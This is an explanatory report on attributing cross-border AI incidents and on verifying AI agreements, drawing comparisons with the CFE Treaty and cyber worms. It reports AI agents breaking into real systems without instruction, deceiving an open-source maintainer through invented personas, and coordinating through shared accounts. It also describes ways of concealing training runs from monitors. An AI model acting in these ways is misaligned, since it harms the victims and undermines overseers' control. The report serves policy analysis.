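# Why AI risks cross borders differently from weapons and cyber tools, and how states can attribute and respond to them

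## What a cross-border AI incident is, and what attribution means

A cross-border AI incident is an event in which an AI system developed or run in one state causes harm, or gains unauthorised access to a computer system, in another. In June 2026 an AI agent that the US company OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the agent a research question about public spending on skin medicines, according to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), and nobody had told it to break into anything.

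Events like this one lend weight to an argument about AI and international security, which goes as follows:

Premise 1: An advanced AI model can harm people in several states at once.

Premise 2: The harm is hard to tie to one person, company or government.

The tools states built for weapons (arms control) and for hacking (tracing an intrusion to a culprit and punishing them) are poorly suited to AI.

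The following sections examine whether both premises are true and whether they support the conclusion, since the old tools might still work well enough even if both premises are true.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, so a fault in one model can appear in many countries on the same day. It is less clear that such a fault would cause serious harm in many countries. The Medicare portal, for instance, held only aggregate figures.

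The claim about blame conflates a factual problem with a legal one. Sometimes the victim cannot find out who was behind the harm. At other times everyone knows the facts, but no settled rule determines whose act it was. Once OpenAI had come forward, the difficulty in the Medicare break-in was mostly legal. Better records would help with the factual problem but not the legal one.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reaches a similar conclusion about liability (the rules on who pays for damage). Tran argues that cross-border harm is built into how companies make and sell AI, because the firms that train, adapt and run a model are often in different countries and no single state's courts and regulators cover them all. Lawfare's *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* would support only half of the conclusion. It deals with governments' own use of AI in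 national security decisions, and it calls approaches that rely on nuclear analogies deeply flawed. But it expects rules for such systems to develop much as they did for hostile cyber operations, with small groups of like-minded states setting their own standards and using sanctions, espionage and prosecution against everyone else. If so, experience with hacking is a better guide than the argument allows, at least where the AI belongs to a government.

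### Models, agents and the people who run them

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, sets the weights through training rather than by hand. Training uses enormous amounts of data to adjust the weights until the model does well at its task, which for a language model is to repeatedly predict the next chunk of text. Most of the models at issue here are what Bengio and colleagues call general-purpose AI, meaning that the same model can do many kinds of task, from writing code to making images.

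The weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Under hosted access, the developer or a cloud company keeps the file on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The host has provider logs, which are records of the prompts, outputs and tool use, and it can cut a customer off. Under open-weight release, the developer publishes the file. Anyone can copy it and run it in another country without the developer's knowledge, and nobody can recall the copies. An investigator who traces an attack to a hosted model can therefore ask the host for its logs, while tracing an attack to an open-weight model may reveal only which file the attacker downloaded.

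An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes how the agent picks a step, observes the result and uses it to pick the next. As a result, an agent can end up doing something its instructions never mentioned. People are still involved, however. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that "autonomy always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task, a password or a tool.

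The operator of a model is the person or body that sets it running on a task. In the Medicare case OpenAI was both developer and operator, which made the case unusually simple. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open-weight model from a US company such as Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm's liability is fairly clear, but the US developer's is unsettled. Different companies can also hold the two roles within a single test. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports Meta's disclosure that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm that conducts such tests for it. Meta was plainly the developer, and Irregular looks like the operator, though Meta had commissioned the work. Lawyers told the newspaper that a victim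 might sue both the company that created an agent and the one that deployed it, and that the defendants might then bring claims against each other.

### What counts as an incident

Some definitions of "cross-border" are broader than others. Tran counts any AI harm whose impact, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state, which includes the case of an Australian mayor who considered suing after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) want to know when one government should call in others, so they use a narrower test of whether containing the incident requires international coordination. They applied a flowchart of such tests to ten incidents and found that five needed an international response, two needed only an alert, and three needed neither. One of the two alerts concerned an autonomous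 agent that had pursued aims at odds with its operator's. By that standard, the Medicare break-in might well warrant only an alert, since OpenAI could stop its agent and Australia could repair its portal without a third country's help.

The definition at the head of this section is wider than the one Gomez and colleagues use, since it requires only that the system and the damage be in different states. It also counts unauthorised access that does no visible damage, but it isn't always clear whether access was unauthorised. OpenAI's agents clearly broke into the Medicare portal, but the cases involving three other Australian bodies in the same period are less clear. At the national health statistics institute, the agents downloaded material that appears to have been public, and their attempts to get past access controls failed. At a Victorian health agency, they used an access key that someone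 had left exposed, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether the data behind it was meant to be open. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a public mapping tool itself supplied the credentials, and the bureau's system then returned internal job logs and configuration data.

The definition also covers only events, so it excludes what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, which are harms that occur continuously across a whole population and have no identifiable start. OpenAI's own figures suggest that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Those users presumably live all over the world, so a cross-border alert system that included this kind of harm would be triggered constantly. The problem is real, but states would have no intruder to trace and no particular moment at which to warn a neighbour.

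### Four kinds of event

Most lists of AI risks sort them by cause. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks; Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, distinguish misuse, accidents and structural effects. Either scheme serves a company that wants to prevent harm. For a government that has to respond to harm they are too coarse, because a foreign intelligence service and a lone fraudster both count as misuse. Four kinds of event are worth separating here:

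- Use by a state: in 2025 Anthropic, a US developer, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had turned its agent Claude Code on technology firms and government agencies.
- Misuse by a private actor: a fraudster runs an agent that keeps up romance scams with hundreds of people, some of them abroad.
- Uninstructed action, a harmful act by an agent that no person ordered or permitted: the Medicare break-in.
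- Spread of a model by theft or copying: a thief moves a developer's unpublished weights to a server in another country, or a stranger there downloads an open-weight model.

"Who did it?" is a different question in each.

When a state may be behind the act, attribution means establishing whether it sponsored the act. The developer of a hosted model can see which accounts sent the requests, but it cannot tell directly from its logs whether the people behind the accounts worked for a government. In the case it linked to China, Anthropic said with "high confidence" that they did. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) notes that the company did not reveal how it had reached that view, so outsiders have had to take the link largely on trust.

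In cases of private misuse, an investigator is looking for a person. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how little evidence victims have. The target of a romance scam sees only an invented persona, and the owner of an attacked server has a record of the requests but not of the account that directed them. Governments also cannot always tell private misuse from use by a state. Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, someone released a fake audio clip in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Boulanin and colleagues treat the clip as a model for election interference in Russia's interest, but nobody has firmly established that Russia was directly involved in making it.

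When an AI agent does something nobody instructed it to do, there is no culprit in the ordinary sense, since nobody wanted the result. Attribution then means establishing who set the task, who gave the agent its access, and who should have noticed. The law is not ready for such cases. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports law professor Gabriel Weil's observation that OpenAI would be responsible if one of its employees broke into another company. The law currently treats the same act by an agent very differently. Proof is also difficult, because an operator who had ordered a break-in would have every reason to call it uninstructed, and a foreign government would struggle to refute that without seeing the logs.

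When a model spreads, attribution means finding out who took or released the weights and who is running them now, possibly years later. An open-weight model's release names the developer, but the current user may be anybody. Gomez and colleagues propose that governments treat the theft of weights as an international matter before anyone has confirmed harm, because the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does afterwards. By contrast, California's law on frontier models, SB 53, counts stolen weights as a critical incident only when death, injury or property damage follows.

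One of the four kinds can also lead to another. A state might steal a model and lose control of its copy. If the copy then harms people by acting without instructions, the victims might look for the model's original developer, who had nothing to do with the action.

### Three senses of attribution

"Attribution" has three meanings in this report, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Technical attribution is finding out which machines, model, developer or operator an activity came from. Political attribution is a government's public or private statement that a named actor is to blame. Legal attribution is the finding, under the international law of state responsibility, that conduct counts as the conduct of a state.

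In the Medicare case, technical attribution succeeded but legal attribution to a state did not. OpenAI searched its own records and identified the model, the task and the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review covered billions of agent runs. OpenAI then published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which makes clear who developed and operated the agent. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made a political attribution by publicly naming an OpenAI agent as the intruder. But a private company's acts do not ordinarily count as acts of its home state, and nothing on the public record suggests that the US government ordered or ran the test, so that record gives no basis for legally attributing the intrusion to the United States.

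OpenAI could still be liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the phrase "legal attribution gap" for a problem within ordinary law: which legal person an agent acts for, whether that person had the authority to do what the agent did, and who is liable for the loss. An Australian court could in principle decide all of these questions against OpenAI without addressing the responsibility of the United States.

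*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides attribution differently, into whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. It states that a finding on one of these does not entail a finding on another, which is also true of the three senses used here. However, the scheme is meant for autonomous weapons and starts with which state's system acted, and in the Medicare portal case no state's system did.

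Political and legal attribution also differ in the evidence they need. A government can name a culprit based on secret intelligence, but the accused state cannot test such a claim. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that any workable legal standard would have to exclude claims of this kind, though it does not say how the rule should be worded. An accusation may therefore be correct but unusable in court. Anthropic's statement about the Chinese group becomes political attribution only if a government adopts it, because Anthropic is not a government.

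Legal attribution may differ when the operator is a public body. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* reports that the AI Security Institute, part of the British government, found 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across 122 of its own test sessions. In the worst of them, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online personas to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic and OpenAI made the models, but a state organ ran them, and the law of state responsibility treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own.

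## Comparing AI with conventional weapons and arms control

In conventional arms control, states agree to limit weapons such as tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, and check that the others keep to the limits. This depends on three facts. Inspectors can count the weapons and visit the bases that hold them. Armies own the weapons, so a government that signs a treaty can order its own forces to comply. And a conventional attack usually leaves evidence of where it came from. For example, radar can trace a shell back to a gun, and a tank has to drive across the border.

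### How the CFE Treaty worked

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) put numbers on almost everything. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the two alliances of the Cold War, signed it in Paris in November 1990. It covered the land between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and one of its main aims was to remove either side's ability to launch a surprise attack. Under the treaty's text, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) hosts, each alliance could keep the following in that area:

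- 20,000 battle tanks
- 30,000 armoured combat vehicles
- 20,000 pieces of artillery
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

Smaller zones had lower ceilings. In the central zone, which included Germany and Poland, each alliance could have only 7,500 tanks in active units.

These numbers would have meant little without an agreed definition of a tank. Under the treaty, a tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre, among other things. The negotiators also closed some loopholes. For example, a state might have avoided the ceiling by moving infantry fighting vehicles from its army to its internal security forces, so any such vehicles those forces held beyond the first 1,000 counted towards it.

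To allow verification, each state told the others how much equipment it had and where, and then had to accept a quota of inspections. A report on the treaty by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists the quotas for both declared and undeclared sites and relates the chance of catching a violation to the number of inspections. States could also watch each other by satellite, and promised not to hide equipment from view. Weapons in long-term storage had to stay behind a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates. A state had to give 42 days' notice before taking them out, apart from a small allowance for maintenance.

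By September 1994 the parties had destroyed more than 18,000 pieces of equipment, about a third of them Russian, according to the encyclopedia entry *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*. Good verification was only part of the reason. According to another reference entry, *CFE Treaty*, the cuts fell mainly on Soviet forces, which would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. The treaty broke down when hostility returned, with Russia suspending its participation in 2007 and withdrawing in 2023.

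### The same tests applied to AI

The table compares a tank with a model's weights and with the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models.

| Test | Battle tank | Model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more | Millions of dollars and a factory | Almost nothing | Tens of thousands of dollars and one of very few factories |
| Visibility | Satellites can see it in the open | Fits on a storage drive | One fits in a suitcase; thousands need a large building and a lot of power |
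| Usual owner | A state's armed forces | A company, or anyone if the weights are open | A company |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Most use | Most use |
| Place of launch | Where the tank is | Any suitable server, possibly rented abroad | Where the server is |
| States within reach | Those it can drive to | Any state with internet access | Any state with internet access |

The biggest difference is that AI models are much easier to copy than weapons. A little cheating on the CFE Treaty was tolerable because a surprise attack across Europe would have needed thousands of tanks, so an army that hid fifty would have gained very little. A hidden copy of a model's weights, by contrast, can do everything the original can. Its holder still needs chips to run it, and a great many to run it on a large scale, but one agent may be enough to break into a badly protected server.

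AI is also harder to monitor than conventional weapons. A satellite picture can show a data centre, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that knowing what a data centre is doing is much harder than locating it. Testing commercial products would not be enough, because it would miss models that a company or government uses only in private.

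The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks that belonged to the governments that signed it. Governments mostly don't own AI models, so those that signed an AI agreement would have to make their companies comply through national law. If a company broke the rules anyway, other states would have to work out whether its government was behind the violation, which is rarely in doubt with an armoured division because the state commands it.

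Civilian use of AI rules out a numerical limit like the one the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) placed on tanks. That limit deprived civilians of nothing because they had no use for tanks. But hospitals, banks and schools use the same general-purpose models that a hacker might, so a limit on the number of copies would harm them. It would also be almost impossible to verify.

A person in one state can rent a server in a second and use it to attack a third, so the server's location is weak evidence of who is responsible. AI can also be used against many states at once. An intercontinental missile can reach almost any state, but each warhead hits one place, whereas copies of one AI model can attack computers in dozens of states on the same day.

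### Weapons that are harder to control than tanks

Comparing AI with tanks exaggerates how unusual AI is, because tanks are among the easiest weapons to control. Small arms are closer to AI in some respects, since millions of civilians own them and they are easy to hide. Factories normally stamp a serial number on each rifle, but the number is little help in tracing a rifle after several undocumented sales. An investigator who recovers the rifle may be able to identify the manufacturer but not the person who fired it, much as an investigator may be able to identify the developer of an open-weight model but not the person who used it. The main difference is that copying a model is far easier than making another rifle.

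Some weapons cross borders as easily as AI does. Wind carries nuclear fallout into neighbouring states, and a contagious pathogen can spread around the world. Arms control has had more success with fallout than with pathogens. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other states could detect them from far away. They left out underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that seismologists could not always tell such a test from an earthquake, so a ban would have required intrusive inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons completely, but it has no routine inspections, and a laboratory can grow a pathogen from a small sample with equipment that also has medical uses.

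A harm can cross borders and still be suitable for arms control. But verification is difficult when a weapon is easy to copy, easy to hide and hard to distinguish from civilian work. Pathogens and AI models have all three properties.

### Chips as something to count

One input to AI, the advanced chip, is much more like a tank. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, housed in large buildings, and only a few factories can make them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare chips with uranium, which states could control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location. They also want states to deter dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them. Baker and colleagues also prefer to count chips, arguing that electricity has too many other uses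 and that data and algorithms take up too little space.

The largest sites are few enough for inspectors to cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts. It cites a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. The range for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000. Anyone looking for small sites by their power use would also have to rule out hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores.

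However, chips go missing more easily than tanks. They are commercial goods, and a black market already exists because the United States restricts their export to China. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. A government that relied on a chip count would therefore need a way to detect when chips had left the location their owner declared.

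### Ways to verify an AI agreement

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation, and would ban undeclared ones. According to the framework in Baker and colleagues, a cheat would have four options:

- describe a run falsely;
- describe it honestly and hope that nobody notices it breaks the rules;
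- carry out a secret run in a known data centre;
- build a secret data centre.

A rational state that wanted to cheat would use the method inspectors were least likely to detect, so the agreement would be about as reliable as its weakest check.

**Location checks** help to find chips that someone has diverted to a secret site. Nvidia already has such a system. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reports that the company will require non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud firms that rent out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment in person after delivery. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications. Signals in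 optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and a smuggler can add delay but not remove it, so a chip whose reply arrives two milliseconds after a query can't be more than about 200 kilometres away.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could route location signals through proxy servers. That seems a weak objection to a delay test, since a proxy only makes the chip look further away, unless the smuggler has also copied the chip's digital identity onto a machine at the approved site. His other objection, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports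 that Chinese firms rent chips abroad. US lawmakers have responded with two bills, one that would require chipmakers to track the chips and another that would let the government regulate remote access to them.

**Inventories** address the same problem by tracking the supply of chips. If factories report every chip they make and owners report every chip they hold, comparing the totals shows how many are missing, but not where they are. The count can miss older chips, because owners can leave out any they bought before it began. To find hidden sites, investigators could use satellites or look for unusual power use, but *How to Catch a GPU* notes that checking power use requires the local electricity company's help, which a hostile government could prevent. Monitoring internet traffic from outside wouldn't reveal a training run, because the characteristic exchanges between chips stay on the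 data centre's internal network.

**Inspection of data centres** borrows most directly from older treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave, and cites START, a US-Soviet treaty on nuclear weapons, as a precedent. It rates the idea as highly feasible and achievable within two years, partly because data centres already have fences and cameras. The CFE storage sites, with their fence and three gates, worked similarly. Inspectors would also point cameras at the chips to check that nobody swapped or modified them. These measures would show that the chips were still there, but much less about what they were computing.

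One option is to restrict what AI chips can do. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes limiting how quickly chips can exchange data with each other. Large-scale training requires constant exchange among many chips, whereas running an existing model generally requires less. Under such limits, a data centre could keep serving customers but could not easily train a new model.

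**Records of training runs** would show how the chips had been used, if nobody had falsified them. In Daley's example, companies would keep tamper-evident logs, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when the two didn't match.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose a way to detect AI training without trusting the datacentre's operator. In the usual method of training, thousands of chips do a step of work, combine their results and start the next step together, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method tracks this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated power data, it caught at least 96% of unconcealed training runs, while wrongly flagging 1% of the cases in which the chips were only running models. They then tested eight ways of hiding training, and the only one that worked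 was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training tests, concealment also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

These figures are promising, but they come from simulations, and nobody has shown that the method works as well in a real data centre whose owner is trying to defeat it. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about one false alarm a day if inspectors tested a thousand compliant data centres daily.

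*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes through the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could then compare the operator's declarations with this raw record. It would not help with secret data centres, which the paper leaves out of scope.

Each of these methods risks giving away secrets. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also reveals weaknesses. The problem may be worse for AI, because a rival who steals the weights during an inspection has the model itself. Baker and colleagues suggest using secure hardware that runs a test on the model and releases only a brief result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has used this kind of technology in a pilot with Anthropic,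 but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

### What escapes a chip count

Counting chips provides no information about model weights that have already left a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that jointly monitoring a data centre's network traffic could make it harder to move weights out improperly. Such monitoring would not help with a model that the developer had deliberately published.

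Small-scale use of AI is also hard to verify. The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues is designed for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they acknowledge that dangerous use of a leading model may need far less computing power. They think two of their six kinds of verification might extend to smaller uses, though both still need considerable research. One relies on security features built into chips, and the other uses devices that intercept data sent between chips.

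More efficient training is a slower but perhaps more serious problem. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, a threshold that used to cover that model no longer does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state could do the research in a small secret data centre and then use the results in a large monitored one. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in declared training runs, but they would miss the research if the state also did the training in secret. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could keep a given level of capability out of reach indefinitely, since chips also become more powerful and more plentiful. They would use verification to gain time for governments to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

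The Medicare break-in would have escaped for a simpler reason. The hardware was not secret, and OpenAI could have declared every chip and training run, yet its agent could still have broken into the portal. The CFE Treaty had the same limitation, since it controlled how many tanks a state could have and not what the state did with them. That mattered less in Europe because having fewer tanks made the feared attack harder to carry out. A lower limit on chips might delay the next generation of models, but it would not make an existing agent less likely to misbehave.

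### Which parts of arms control carry over

States can apply the declarations, inventories, monitored gates and inspections of arms control to large data centres. They can also set up a standing committee like the CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group, where states could raise suspicions and settle what the treaty's terms meant. Power meters and traffic records will produce many ambiguous readings, and the parties will need somewhere to discuss them before anyone makes an accusation.

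States would also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a technical expert. Better instruments would not remove the need for a similar judgement about AI.

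AI agreements can't rely on state ownership the way conventional arms control does, but a duty to report could partly replace it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations on their own chips or territory, since they are likely to notice them before foreign inspectors do. A failure to report would then be evidence of complicity but not proof, because a government might have missed the violation through poor monitoring.

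The political conditions of 1990 are missing too. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither includes verification or enforcement, so they don't amount to arms control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). That month, twenty-two political leaders called for the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance, but the two leading AI powers did not sign, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Researchers from both countries are at least working together on the technical side. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines several approaches to verification and finds that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

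Of the methods used in conventional arms control, fixed definitions and evidence of origin work least well for AI. A vehicle that met the definition of a tank in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe would still meet it today, but a threshold for AI training runs may need revising every year or two. A power meter can show that somebody trained a model in a particular building, but not which of the model's later users sent an agent into a hospital's computers in another country.

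## Comparing AI with earlier cyber tools

AI is more like hacking tools than like tanks. Code costs almost nothing to copy, private companies and individuals own most of it, and an attacker can use it from another continent. Anyone who thinks that AI crosses borders in a new way therefore has to show how it differs from hacking tools. Global reach isn't enough of a difference, because some hacking tools spread around the world long before AI agents existed.

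### Two worms that went too far

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the internet, apparently to see how far it would go. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes", so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That was often enough to fill machines with copies until they became too slow to use. Within about a day the worm had reached thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of all those online. Most of the internet was American at the time, so the episode is better evidence about losing control of a program than about programs crossing borders.

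NotPetya is a clearer case. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. If a multinational had one office in Ukraine, the malware could spread from there through the company's whole network. NotPetya reached more than 60 countries and stopped work at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the US drug maker Merck. It even hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

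Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. Britain and the United States did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, and Russia denied responsibility. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, code that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue but lost control of it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry worm in May, and Russian hackers used it in NotPetya in June. States might likewise use AI models that were developed in a rival state and then stolen or published.

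Cyber tools also cross borders and spread by theft and copying. If AI differs from them, it must be in how hard it is to find out who was responsible, or in what the tool can do without instructions.

### How investigators attribute an intrusion

Investigators rarely find one piece of conclusive evidence. They combine clues, each of which an attacker might have faked, and become more confident as more clues agree.

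| Clue | What it can reveal | Effect of using an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Who controlled the servers and accounts | Weaker if the agent opens its own accounts; stronger if a company hosts the model |
| Malware | Links to earlier attacks | Weaker |
| Working hours | The attacker's time zone | Weaker |
| Language | The attacker's native language | Weaker |
| Mistakes | A real name or location | Weaker for finding a person, but agents make mistakes of their own |
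| Choice of target | Who had a motive | Unchanged if a person chose the target; misleading if nobody did |
| Secret intelligence | Orders and private conversations | Mostly unchanged if somebody gave an order |

**Infrastructure** means the servers, internet addresses and accounts behind an attack. In 2013 the security company Mandiant accused a unit of the Chinese army of a long espionage campaign, partly because the hackers nearly always connected from addresses registered in Shanghai. More careful hackers route their traffic through other people's machines, and an AI agent can do the same. It can also create its own accounts. In one test described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an agent signed up with a free email provider and used the address to open an account on PyPI, a public library of software packages. An investigator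 who traced the address would have found no person behind it. If the agent runs on a hosted model, though, the provider's logs may hold a record that an ordinary hacker would never have created.

Malware helps investigators identify attackers because programmers reuse their own code. Attackers could already forge this clue before AI. Before the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, attackers planted details in their malware to make it resemble a North Korean group's work, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence (GRU) officers with the attack. AI weakens the clue further because a model can write new code for every attack. Two attacks may also share a style only because unrelated attackers used the same model.

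**Working hours** can reveal an attacker's time zone. The security company FireEye reported in 2014 that a group known as APT28 had built nearly nine in ten of its malware samples during the working day in Moscow. An AI agent can work all night. Its operator may still keep office hours, but investigators will have far less evidence of those hours if the operator only starts the agent and occasionally approves a step.

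Language was never a very reliable clue to who was behind an attack. WannaCry displayed its ransom demand in 28 languages, and analysts who compared the versions concluded that the writer was probably fluent in Chinese, but governments later blamed North Korea. Language models write well in many languages, so clumsy phrasing will be rarer. The operator's prompts might reveal more, but the victim doesn't see them.

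Mistakes can be the best evidence. In 2016 a Russian officer posing as a lone hacker called Guccifer 2.0 reportedly forgot once to switch on the service that hid his location. An AI agent has no home address to reveal, but it can make other mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that used the anonymity network Tor during a test. The unusual traffic set off the institute's own security alarm. This helped the operator, who could see the machine the agent was running on, but it would have been much less useful to a victim, who would have seen only traffic from Tor.

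**Choice of target** pointed strongly to Russia in the case of NotPetya, which entered through Ukrainian tax software the day before a Ukrainian national holiday. This inference assumes that someone chose the target. In some of the 2026 tests, agents attacked real companies that happened to share a name with a fictional one, so listing a victim's enemies would not have helped identify the source. Even when a person does choose the target, the clue is less reliable if agents are cheap to run, because an attacker can hit many irrelevant targets as cover.

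**Secret intelligence** often establishes who was behind a cyberattack. Dutch spies reportedly got inside the network of a Russian hacking group and watched its staff through a security camera. If a government orders an attack by AI, its officials will still discuss it, and other governments may still overhear them, but fewer people need to know about the attack than if human hackers carried it out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that it gets much harder to identify who is behind an act when a few people have large numbers of AI agents working for them. If nobody ordered the attack, spies will find no order, but they can also miss one that was given, so failing to find an order is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

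AI most weakens the clues that depend on human habits. These are the clues available to private security companies and to states without large spy agencies, so AI probably widens the gap between governments that can attribute an attack themselves and those that have to trust an ally.

AI also makes skill a weaker clue to who carried out an operation. Investigators have often suspected a state when an operation looked too difficult for anyone else, but that inference fails if criminals can rent the same ability.

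### Acts that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers then searched their own records. Meanwhile, the UK institute had its own incident, which involved 19 unsanctioned actions and invented personas.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

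Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, about a fifth, but this is not a reliable estimate of its natural rate of misbehaviour because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used these accounts. Some prompts also contained an error that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though this doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

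The agents had no instructions for or against deceiving people. AISI isn't sure when, or how far, their reasoning treated the people they contacted as real. AISI found no resulting harm. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a sealed environment. AISI says that several cases only narrowly avoided harm, and that this depended on people being careful.

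Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real organisations. These tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Google and Meta had similar incidents, and all three companies were using the testing firm Irregular, which Meta blamed.

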